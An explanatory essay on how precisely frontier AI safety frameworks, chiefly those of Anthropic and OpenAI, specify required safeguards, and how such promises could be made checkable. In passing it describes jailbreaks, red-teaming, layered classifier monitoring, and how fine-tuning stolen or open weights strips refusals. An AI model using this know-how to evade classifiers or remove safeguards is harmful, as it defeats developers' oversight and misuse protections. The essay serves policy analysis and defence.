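# How precisely frontier AI safety frameworks specify the safeguards they require

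## What do frontier safety frameworks promise about safeguards?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publicly states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Severe here means catastrophic, which Anthropic (2023), in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, described as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. The dangers these documents cover overlap heavily. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) names cyber risk, biological risk and the automation of AI research as the three categories that the main frontier companies track.

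### The if-then structure

Most frameworks center on a conditional promise. The developer describes a dangerous ability, called the capability threshold, and commits to certain protections, called safeguards, once a model has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research synthesis chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a typical example. If a model proves able to give novices meaningful help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

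METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared the twelve frameworks then public in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in all but three, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, argues that tying safeguards to a trigger fixed in advance keeps a developer from paying for them years too early or starting on them too late.

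Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, an idea borrowed from the US rules for handling dangerous germs. A model needed ASL-3 protection if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what search engines and textbooks already offer, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic then had to secure the model well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal it, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense. It also had to adopt "strong misuse prevention measures", including automated detection of misuse, and have experts try intensively to provoke dangerous behaviour from the model before release.

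The frameworks promise different safeguards at different stages. Anthropic's 2023 policy required security measures before the company trained an ASL-3 model, and measures against misuse before it deployed one. Deployment included use by Anthropic's own staff, since an employee, or someone with a stolen employee login, can misuse an unreleased model. OpenAI's current framework, in the passages that METR reproduces, requires safeguards against misuse before deployment and suitable security during development for a model that reaches the High threshold. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model.

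A developer may reach a threshold before its safeguards are ready. METR found that, as of December 2025, nine of the twelve companies had set conditions for holding back deployment and eight for stopping development. These commitments have since weakened. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

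The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds, applied in sequence. The first is the capability threshold. The second is whether the model, with its safeguards running, is safe enough to deploy or train further. The developer ordinarily makes this second judgement about its own work.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied enhanced safeguards to new models in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Each company's own tests could not rule out that its model might help someone create a biological weapon. The companies acted as a precaution, without having established that the models had crossed the relevant threshold.

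### Deployment safeguards and security safeguards

One kind of safeguard is meant to stop people from misusing a model through the developer's own service, and the other is meant to stop them from taking the model and running it elsewhere.

A deployment safeguard limits the harm from a model in use. Anthropic was already using one example, a classifier, when it wrote its first policy. The classifier is a separate model that reads what users type and what Claude answers, and flags harmful exchanges so that the company can act on them. Other deployment safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and restricting who may use it.

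A security safeguard protects the model itself, above all its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. In the same 2023 policy, Anthropic restricted access to the weights to staff whose jobs require it, and paired this rule with a programme to detect insider threats. It called security safeguards "containment measures" because some of the risk comes from merely possessing a powerful model, before anyone has sold or released it.

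Someone who steals a model's weights can escape every deployment safeguard. Classifiers are programs that run on the developer's servers, between the user and the model, so a thief who runs the weights on other machines can leave them out. Usage monitoring, identity checks and the power to close abusive accounts also depend on the developer running the service. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so its effects remain in the stolen copy, but the thief can remove the refusals by training the model further (fine-tuning).

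The evidence on how hard that is comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, so every user is in the same position as someone who has stolen a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous material in a way that resists tampering, but Bengio and colleagues cite work that undid such methods with fewer than 100 training examples. Removing the dangerous material before training seems to hold up better, but it works by keeping the model from acquiring the ability, so it is of little use to a developer whose model has already crossed a capability threshold.

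Even perfect security for a model's weights does not stop a customer from asking the model for help with a weapon, so developers need deployment safeguards as well. METR found that all twelve frameworks it reviewed promise some deployment safeguard, and all but Naver's also promise some protection for weights.

### Where the frameworks came from

The idea of a frontier safety framework came before any company published one. Anthropic credits it to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic published its own policy on 19 September 2023 and describes itself as the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI followed that December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

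A few days after Google DeepMind's publication, governments made publishing a safety framework close to an industry norm. At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The third paragraph of the commitments covers safeguards. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies were to explain "how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented to keep risks within defined thresholds". Its two examples, modifying how a system behaves and "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights", correspond to the two kinds of safeguard.

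Because of the word "how" in that paragraph, a company could satisfy it by describing how it will choose safeguards later, without naming any. The fourth paragraph is firmer about consequences. In the extreme, signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds. But the company itself assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough.

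Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. Seven of today's twelve frameworks first appeared close to the deadline, in February 2025, the month of the French summit. METR already counted twelve that March, and in November 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote of "at least 12".

The number has hardly changed since, but the companies have revised their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the 43 public versions of the twelve companies' frameworks that could be found. The dates below come from that collection, which runs to about September 2026.

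| Developer | Framework | First published | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 (beta) | 2, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 | 2.0, July 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | 1.0 |
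| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, now Advanced AI Scaling Framework | February 2025 | 2, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, since renamed | February 2025 (draft) | June 2026 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | unchanged |
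| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | unchanged |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | February 2025 | unchanged |

The usual count of frontier safety frameworks is twelve, though it depends slightly on which documents one includes. It leaves out the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. The second version of that framework, dated July 2026, is cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The count also leaves out two Seoul signatories, IBM and Samsung, because their documents are of a different kind. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

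*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories had not published a safety framework as promised, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu). In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute was still telling Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the French company Mistral.

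Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain a framework and to give each update to the AI Office, an EU regulator. As a result, a company's promises may now be spread across more than one document. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a second, compliance-focused document alongside the original framework. Zhu found that when Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance document without telling readers in its account of the revision where they had gone.

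Revisions also tend to reduce what a framework promises. Zhu compared commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and classed 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) as weakening the commitment, removing it or moving it out of the framework. Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact share is uncertain, but it stayed between 67% and 78% whichever company Zhu left out. Any statement about what a developer has promised should therefore specify the framework version.

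### When a duty begins, and what it is

Thresholds get most of the attention in these documents, and developers often write them with some care. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk, as METR quotes it, specifies whom the model would have to help (a novice with basic technical training), to do what (create a known threat) and compared with what (the tools available in 2021). People can still disagree about whether a given model's help is "meaningful", but the question is clearly defined. If a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI commits to having "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before deployment. On its own, that sentence sets a deadline but doesn't specify the type or number of safeguards, so it could describe a single classifier or ten layers of defence.

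The Seoul commitments have the same imbalance. According to a note to the commitments, "it should be possible to assess whether" a model has breached a threshold, but the text has no equivalent sentence for mitigations. Signatories commit to having processes for monitoring whether their mitigations are adequate, but nothing requires that anyone else be able to reach the same conclusion.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of all twelve frameworks, starts from the question "what do the Frameworks actually commit each company to do?" A framework's thresholds specify when a developer's duty begins, but only its safeguard text can specify what the developer then has to build. Whether that text is precise enough to do so is an open question for each framework.

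## What makes a safeguard requirement clear enough to check?

A requirement is checkable if two competent outsiders with the relevant facts would agree on whether the developer has met it. The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit applied much the same test to a data-security order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018). A music-sharing program on a billing manager's work computer at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, ordered the company to run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data.

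The court held the FTC's order against LabMD unenforceable. The judges imagined the FTC trying to enforce it by alleging that LabMD's programme lacked a particular measure. LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme doesn't need the measure, an equally qualified expert for the FTC would testify that it does, and nothing in the order would settle which of them was right.

Courts want unusual clarity because the penalties are severe, in this case up to $41,484 for each day of violation. A company's own safety framework can be useful with looser wording. But outsiders who ask whether a company has "robust" safeguards are in the same position as the two experts, and there are several reasons they might be unable to answer.

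### Vague, ambiguous, incomplete or undisclosed

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall. However carefully we measure him, we can't settle whether he is "tall". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people disagree with one another about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and are also inconsistent in their own answers.

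"Robust" has the same problem. Suppose a classifier stops every known jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into answering a dangerous request), but a skilled tester finds a new one after forty hours. Two experts could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the classifier is robust, partly because the word leaves out what the safeguard has to withstand.

NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for people who specify spacecraft and software, lists "robust", "sufficient", "adequate", "appropriate" and "minimize" as unverifiable terms, along with other words ending in "-ly" or "-ize". OpenAI's promise of "robust" safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk contains three such terms. Similarly, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon considers whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate" the risks, and Microsoft considers whether they "effectively reduce"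 potential harms.

An ambiguous requirement can be read in more than one way. Anthropic's compliance document, as Zhu quotes it, contains the sentence "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness." The reviewers might be independent of the engineers who built the controls, or independent of Anthropic. An internal audit team would satisfy only the first reading. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, was also about an ambiguous requirement, which left unclear whether dangerous cyber ability triggered a duty by itself or only together with long-range autonomy.

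Ambiguity is easier to fix than vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a speaker can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which meaning was intended, but can't settle a borderline case of a vague word that way, because the word's ordinary meaning has no cut-off. Anthropic could clarify "independently" in one sentence, but making "robust" precise requires a developer to choose a standard for what counts as robust.

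If a framework lists safeguards that a developer "may include", such as classifiers, account bans and identity checks, the developer can use none of them and still comply with that provision. "Must include" would set a minimum that someone with access could check, even if the list left room for other measures. Anthropic's policy has a related clause, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest that Anthropic specify the conditions that would trigger a consultation.

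A framework can also include a placeholder level, a whole safeguard level that the developer has named but not yet specified. NASA discourages blanks marked "to be determined". In its checklist, it tells authors to put in their best estimate, mark it as unresolved, and record who will resolve it and by when.

Finally, a developer may have a definite standard that it doesn't disclose. It might promise "strong" access controls in public while an internal manual requires two named people to approve every copy of the weights. An auditor could resolve the ambiguity by reading the manual. If the manual also requires only "strong" controls, the auditor may have to report that compliance can't be determined. Outsiders can't tell which is the case. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that a provider with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes,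 so vague public wording is weak evidence about what a company does.

### A general requirement can still be checkable

A term can be general without being vague. "Prime number", for example, covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases.

The same is true of rules for behaviour. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, contrast a motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed". The speed limit applies to every driver and vehicle, and it leaves drivers free to choose how they keep to it. It is an outcome requirement, meaning one that names the result to reach and leaves the means open. A measure requirement names the thing to build or do. Either type can be vague or checkable, as these invented examples show:

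| | Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Measure requirement | "We will use strong access controls." | "Two named employees must approve every copy of the weights." |
| Outcome requirement | "We will keep the weights safe." | "Ten hired attackers must fail to copy the weights in 60 days." |

A requirement can specify a result precisely and leave the method open, but the literature on regulation tends to blur the difference between asking for a result and being vague. Schuett and colleagues, for example, note that "outcome-based regulation" is another name for regulation by broad principles. NASA's engineers are supposed to state what is needed, with numbers and tolerances, and leave out how to provide it. In the LabMD case, the Eleventh Circuit gave an example of an order that would have been easy to enforce, a command to eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorised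 programs. This is also an outcome requirement, because LabMD could have met it by locking down its computers in any way it liked.

Security outcomes are harder to check than compliance with speed limits. Police can measure a car's speed directly, but nobody can directly observe that a criminal gang would fail to steal a model. A year without a known theft might mean that nobody tried, or that nobody noticed. Anthropic's 2023 standard for ASL-3 required that non-state attackers be unlikely to steal the weights, which specifies both an attacker and a result. Experts might still never settle whether theft is "unlikely" unless they agree on what would count as evidence.

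### Six things to specify

To be checkable, a requirement must specify what the developer is protecting, which attacker it is protecting against, what measure it must take or result it must achieve, what evidence is needed, who judges whether the requirement is met, and when it must be met.

A requirement that answers most of these questions may still not be clear enough to check. The FTC's order listed eleven types of personal information to protect and required written assessments, on a twenty-year schedule, from an independent professional with specified qualifications. But it specified no attacker, and the only result it required was a "reasonably designed" programme. A court struck down the order because of that phrase.

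The promise "we will apply robust security to model weights" can be made checkable in six steps. The figures below are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

1. Name the asset. "Model weights" becomes "every copy of the weights of a model that has reached our biological weapons threshold, including backups, snapshots saved during training and copies held by cloud providers". Nobody can now argue that a theft from a cloud provider's servers, or of a snapshot from the week before training ended, falls outside the promise.
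2. Name the attacker, say "ten skilled people with $1 million to spend and one employee's login". This settles whether the developer has promised to keep out a foreign intelligence service (it hasn't) and whether it can excuse a theft on the ground that the thieves had a stolen password (it can't).
3. Replace "robust" with a result: the attackers "fail to copy more than 1% of the weights within 60 days". That settles what counts as a theft, and whether it would be good enough to detect the thieves after they had left with the weights. The developer could name a measure here instead, such as two-person approval for every copy. A measure is easier to inspect, but the developer would still be in compliance if attackers found a way around it.
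4. Specify the evidence. The developer can't know that such a group would fail, so it commits to a test in which a hired team with those resources attacks the live systems. The two experts from the LabMD case no longer need to agree on whether the system should have measure x, because they can look at whether the team got the weights. This step also rules out a paper review, or a test on a simplified copy of the system.
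5. Name the judge: "an outside security firm that sells us no other services". An internal audit team clearly doesn't qualify. Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing a reviewer with no other paid work for the company, because such work creates a conflict of interest.
6. Set the date: "before anyone uses the model, including our own staff, and every twelve months afterwards". The developer can't release the model first and test later, or rely on a pass from three years ago.

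The full promise is then:

> Once a model reaches our biological weapons threshold, an outside security firm that sells us no other services will attack the live systems that hold its weights, including backups, training snapshots and copies held by cloud providers. The firm will do this before anyone inside or outside the company uses the model, and every twelve months afterwards. It will use ten skilled people, $1 million and one employee's login. We will not let anyone use the model unless the firm publicly certifies that it failed to copy more than 1% of the weights in 60 days.

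This is still an outcome requirement. It doesn't mention encryption, access lists or guards, so the developer can change any of them without revising the text. It is still somewhat vague, since competent people could disagree about who counts as "skilled". The FTC's order dealt with a similar problem by listing professional certificates. A developer can keep reducing the number of borderline cases in this way as long as the remaining ones seem worth the effort.

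A safeguard requirement can be easy to check and still be inadequate. A reviewer could easily verify that a developer had put a password on every server, but the weights might still be easy to steal. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risk. The six elements mainly help with compliance reviews, but they also make it easier to argue about adequacy. A critic can object that the attackers who matter have far more than $1 million to spend, but would find it hard to object as specifically to the word "robust".

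### "Industry-standard", "appropriate", "state of the art" and "commensurate with risk"

Some phrases look more definite than "robust" because they seem to refer to an external standard. How much precision they add depends on whether the reader can find that standard.

The term "industry-standard" doesn't specify which industry, and AI developers, ordinary software companies, banks and defence contractors protect their secrets very differently. It also doesn't specify whether the standard is the one in force when the developer wrote the framework or when it released the model, or whether it means typical practice or best practice. Four industries, two dates and two levels of practice give at least sixteen possible readings.

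In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court held void an Oklahoma statute that punished state contractors for paying less than the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality", because people should not have to "guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". Like a requirement for "industry-standard" safeguards, the statute required contractors to match what others were doing without specifying which others.

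If the industry is frontier AI, there may not be much of a standard to find. The Frontier Model Forum describes mitigations for severe risks as nascent. It presents its own catalogue of them as non-exhaustive, and says that other equally valid approaches exist and that developers choose different ones to suit their circumstances. The standard is also circular, because the companies promising to meet it set it by their own conduct, and if they all relax their safeguards, the standard falls too. Security has a clearer standard than deployment safeguards do, because recognised documents exist. Homewood and colleagues mention that Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an international information security standard. Naming such a document and its edition rules out most of the sixteen readings, though critics may still think the document too weak for model weights.

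"Appropriate" doesn't specify any practice, so whoever judges compliance decides what it requires, and in a voluntary framework that is normally the developer. Listing factors to consider doesn't help much. The FTC ordered LabMD to adopt safeguards "appropriate to" its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data, but the judges still found no meaningful standard in the order, since a list of factors doesn't determine how much protection is required. Amazon is clearer because it follows "appropriately mitigate the risks" with the example of preventing malicious actors from reliably eliciting the dangerous capability. The example partly specifies an outcome by identifying an attacker and a result, but "reliably" needs a number, and Amazon doesn't commit to achieving that outcome by giving it as an example.

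A requirement for "state of the art" safeguards keeps pace with the field, but it doesn't specify which methods count. The newest method may not be the strongest. The Frontier Model Forum's catalogue includes exploratory techniques such as unlearning, which may be easy to reverse, and it is unclear whether a developer that left unlearning out would fall short of the state of the art. It is also unclear whether a method counts once researchers have published it, or only once some company has run it at scale at a tolerable cost.

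An outsider can judge whether safeguards are "commensurate with risk" only with a measure of the risk, a measure of the protection and a rule for matching them. Developers mostly lack a measure of the risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

Developers also measure risk against different baselines. Some compare a model's risk with a fixed point in the past, and others ask how much the model adds to the risk that already exists. Under the second approach, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, the added risk from the developer's own model falls, and weaker protection becomes "commensurate" even though the model hasn't changed. The Frontier Model Forum calls this danger "risk creep". *Safety Frameworks and Standards*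 (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers specify which mitigations apply at each level of risk and justify the choice. An outsider could then look up the required safeguards instead of weighing two unmeasured quantities against each other.

### The case against precision

Schuett and colleagues point out that precise rules can quickly become outdated and can encourage companies to satisfy the letter of a rule without thinking about its purpose. Broad principles adapt better, and they suit situations where nobody is yet sure what conduct would achieve the goal. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues thought this was largely true of frontier AI, because experts disagreed widely about which safety measures would be adequate for which dangerous capabilities, and there were no best practices for testing those capabilities. They advised governments to begin mostly with principles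 and move towards rules over time, and they placed security requirements midway between principles and rules.

This argument is weaker when applied to developers' own frameworks. Schuett and colleagues favor keeping government requirements abstract largely because AI companies have the expertise and private information. A company writing its own framework already has both. Their advice also depends on regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers interpret the principles, but in a voluntary framework the developer often both interprets the principles and decides whether it has complied.

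Measure requirements are the most likely to become outdated. A developer that commits to a particular encryption method may be stuck with it after a better one appears. If it instead specifies the attacker, the required result and the evidence, it can replace every safeguard without rewriting the commitment. Defining the attacker by budget also keeps the requirement up to date to some extent. If the attacking team may use current tools, a team with $1 million becomes more dangerous as AI makes hacking cheaper, so the test gets harder.

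Developers can also revise their frameworks much faster than standards bodies can revise standards. Ziosi and colleagues put the review cycle at the International Organization for Standardization at five years, while Anthropic went from version 1.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in under three years. The drawback is that a developer can loosen an inconvenient number as easily as it can update an outdated one, although outsiders can easily spot a lowered number.

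I find the worry about box-ticking harder to dismiss, but it applies to vague requirements too. Homewood and colleagues warn that compliance reviews can become box-ticking exercises when commitments are vague enough to cover a wide range of behaviour, because almost anything then passes. With a precise test, a developer could still harden its systems against the one test it knows is coming, or hire a testing firm that wants to keep a large client happy. Requiring a result leaves less room for these problems than requiring a checklist of controls, but doesn't eliminate them.

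In some cases, nobody can yet write a precise requirement. The Frontier Model Forum describes threats from advanced autonomous behaviour as entirely novel, with no established way to assess them. If the adversary is the model itself, a hired team is at best a rough substitute, and a developer that invented a pass mark would be claiming to know more than it does. The developer can still make a checkable commitment about how it will work out what is needed. Google DeepMind wrote that it expects the concrete measures for each level of security "to evolve substantially". Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company name the sources it will rely on for new information, explain how it will decide which measures to adopt, and make someone responsible for adopting them. If it also set a deadline, as NASA's checklist specifies for any unresolved requirement, an outsider could check whether that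 person had made the decision on time, even if experts still disagreed about the right safeguard.

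## What deployment safeguards do the frameworks require?

When a model crosses a capability threshold for misuse, developers typically promise to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before they release it. This is an outcome requirement. The frameworks also name many measures, such as refusal training, classifiers and identity checks, but mostly as examples that the developer can use or leave out.

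Anthropic's ASL-3 Deployment Standard, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, required the company to meet seven criteria. But OpenAI's High standard for misuse, which dates from April 2025, lets the company choose which kinds of safeguard to rely on.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 Deployment Standard

The standard applied to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also applied if Anthropic couldn't rule this out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required the company to show that it was "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic's version history lists no change to the standard between October 2024 and the rewrite of February 2026. To meet it, the company had to satisfy these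 criteria:

1. **Threat modelling.** Make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the ways someone could catastrophically misuse the model, and commit to revising the map.
2. **Defence in depth.** Build a series of defensive layers, each designed to catch attempts that got past the ones before.
3. **Red-teaming.** Have testers play the attacker, and show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently.
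4. **Rapid remediation.** Show that it would find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep them from meaningfully increasing anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe.
5. **Monitoring.** Write down in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and review its performance on a "reasonable cadence".
6. **Trusted users.** Set criteria for giving some users a version with weaker safeguards, and show that other controls made up the difference.
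7. **Third-party environments.** Document how models would meet the other criteria when they ran on a partner's systems.

Defence in depth is the closest of these to a measure requirement. An engineer would know from it that one classifier isn't enough and that a second copy of the same classifier wouldn't help. But the requirement includes no number. If attackers make 1,000 attempts and each of two layers stops 90% of those that reach it, ten succeed. If the tricks that fool the first layer also tend to fool the second, the total could be closer to 100. Anthropic gave "a high overall recall rate" as an example of what it wanted, recall being the share of harmful requests that the safeguards catch. Both 90% and 99% are arguably high, but ten times as many attacks succeed at 90%.

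The red-teaming criterion was the most important, because it described what the whole system had to achieve. It was also more specific than "robust". It covered systems open to general users and concerned information that would greatly increase someone's ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools. So a model wouldn't fail for repeating a textbook or helping with an ordinary crime.

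The criterion is unclear mostly because it doesn't specify what "consistently" means. If fifty testers attack a model for a month and one finds a jailbreak that gets answers to three of ten dangerous questions, the attack hasn't succeeded consistently across testers or questions. But if that tester can get the same three answers again the next day, the attack is consistent over time, and it may become available to everyone if the tester posts it online.

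Anthropic deliberately left the number of testing hours, the testers' level of access and a pass mark out of the criterion. It explained in a footnote that a principled pass mark would depend on factors such as how well the company monitored use and how quickly it responded to jailbreaks. That's a reasonable argument against a fixed pass mark for red-teaming alone, since a company that closes jailbreaks within an hour can tolerate more of them than one that takes a month. It's a weaker argument against setting a mark for the system as a whole. Anthropic could, for instance, have limited how many dangerous answers a skilled attacker could collect before the company cut off access, and still been free to use better monitoring to make up for weaker refusals.

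The same footnote contains one of the clearest design constraints in the standard. Because fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to remove, Anthropic expected that a model might be unable to pass red-teaming if the company released its weights or let untrusted users fine-tune it without moderation. An engineer could infer that an ASL-3 model's weights should not be released and that any fine-tuning service would need screening.

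The requirement for rapid remediation gave no deadline in hours, but an engineer with a good threat model could work one out. For example, if a jailbreak lets an attacker get everything they need in a single conversation, only real-time blocking is fast enough, but if the attacker needs weeks of help with failed experiments, a fix within two days might be fast enough. An outsider can't work out the deadline without seeing the threat model.

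The criteria for monitoring and third-party environments were easier to check because they required documents. An auditor could ask for the list of evidence that Anthropic had specified in advance and check its date. That would not show that the list was adequate, because Anthropic chose both the evidence and the range of risk it would accept. The trusted-user criterion also required documents, but it set a target of "equivalent levels of assurance", and equivalence is hard to show when neither level has been quantified.

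Of the six elements, the standard specified the attacker and the date fairly well. Anthropic described it as protection against misuse by non-state actors. The company had to meet it before deployment and approve it again at least once a year. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching users to a weaker model for one subject. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model. The standard specified the evidence only in part, requiring red-teaming but giving no protocol for it. The judges were Anthropic's own chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

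Anthropic had a much more detailed design in mind. When it introduced the standard in October 2024, Anthropic also published a plan with four layers:

- access controls, which would adjust the safeguards for vetted partners with a beneficial use for the model
- real-time classifiers, which would update their score as the model wrote, without waiting for the full answer
- slower monitoring afterwards, in which a cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku, for example) might scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one
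- detection of new jailbreaks, followed by retraining of the classifiers, with changes to the model's prompting as a stopgap

The binding text of Anthropic's policy was vague. The company's plan was detailed enough for an engineer to start work from, but Anthropic called the plan "non-binding", so it could have dropped the real-time classifiers without breaking the policy.

### What Anthropic promises now

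Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its chapters cover industry-wide recommendations, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and governance. It has no chapter on the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, and the AI Safety Levels have moved to an appendix of notes. According to Anthropic, the Roadmap contains detailed safety goals and the Risk Reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. Engineers therefore have to read the Roadmap as well as the policy to learn which safeguards to build.

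According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or exceed the "current collective abilities" of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks and has had hundreds of participants.

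This goal is far more precise than any of the seven criteria. It specifies the safeguard to attack, a group of real people to compare with, the form of the evidence (a report comparing the two sets of findings) and a date. It doesn't name a judge, so Anthropic judges the result itself. The comparison is also a little loose, because the report was to assess whose findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and someone could reasonably rate one severe jailbreak above ten minor ones. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

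However, the goal sets a standard for finding jailbreaks but not for defending against them. Suppose the automated system finds 300 jailbreaks and the bounty hunters find 200. Anthropic would have met its goal, but the goal doesn't specify how many of those jailbreaks it has to block, or whether it can release a model in the meantime. Anthropic also expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, which is reasonable for a research project but would be odd for a condition for releasing a model.

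Better red-teaming is still useful, and an outsider can now check a dated goal, unlike the earlier undefined "consistently". But unlike the ASL-3 standard, this goal wasn't a condition of deployment. Anthropic has since moved it from the Roadmap to an archive of previous goals.

### OpenAI's High standard for misuse

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires "safeguards against misuse meeting High standard" for external deployment of a model that reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical risk or for cybersecurity. A cross-reference leads to an appendix, which begins by requiring safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from misuse. That phrase does not define how much reduction is sufficient. In OpenAI's remaining category, AI self-improvement, the High threshold triggers security controls but no safeguards against misuse.

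The appendix does add a way of organising the argument. OpenAI has to identify every plausible known route from the model to severe harm. It then has to show that at least one of three claims deals with each route. For each claim, it gives examples of safeguards and of tests:

| Claim | Example safeguards | Example tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users can't get the model to help | Refusal training, removing dangerous knowledge, training against jailbreaks | Red-teamers' success for a given amount of resources, public jailbreak bounties |
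| Usage monitoring: OpenAI stops misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable | Classifiers, automatic blocking, human investigators, account bans | Detection accuracy, response times, time to patch a new jailbreak |
| Trust-based access: the people with access won't cause the harm | Identity checks, gradual release, different limits for different users | Monitoring for abuse as access widens |

This is an illustrative list. OpenAI describes the entries as possible examples that it "could consider", and warns readers not to treat them as a definitive or comprehensive list of what it will apply. (On security, the same appendix is firmer and lists practices that OpenAI "will require".)

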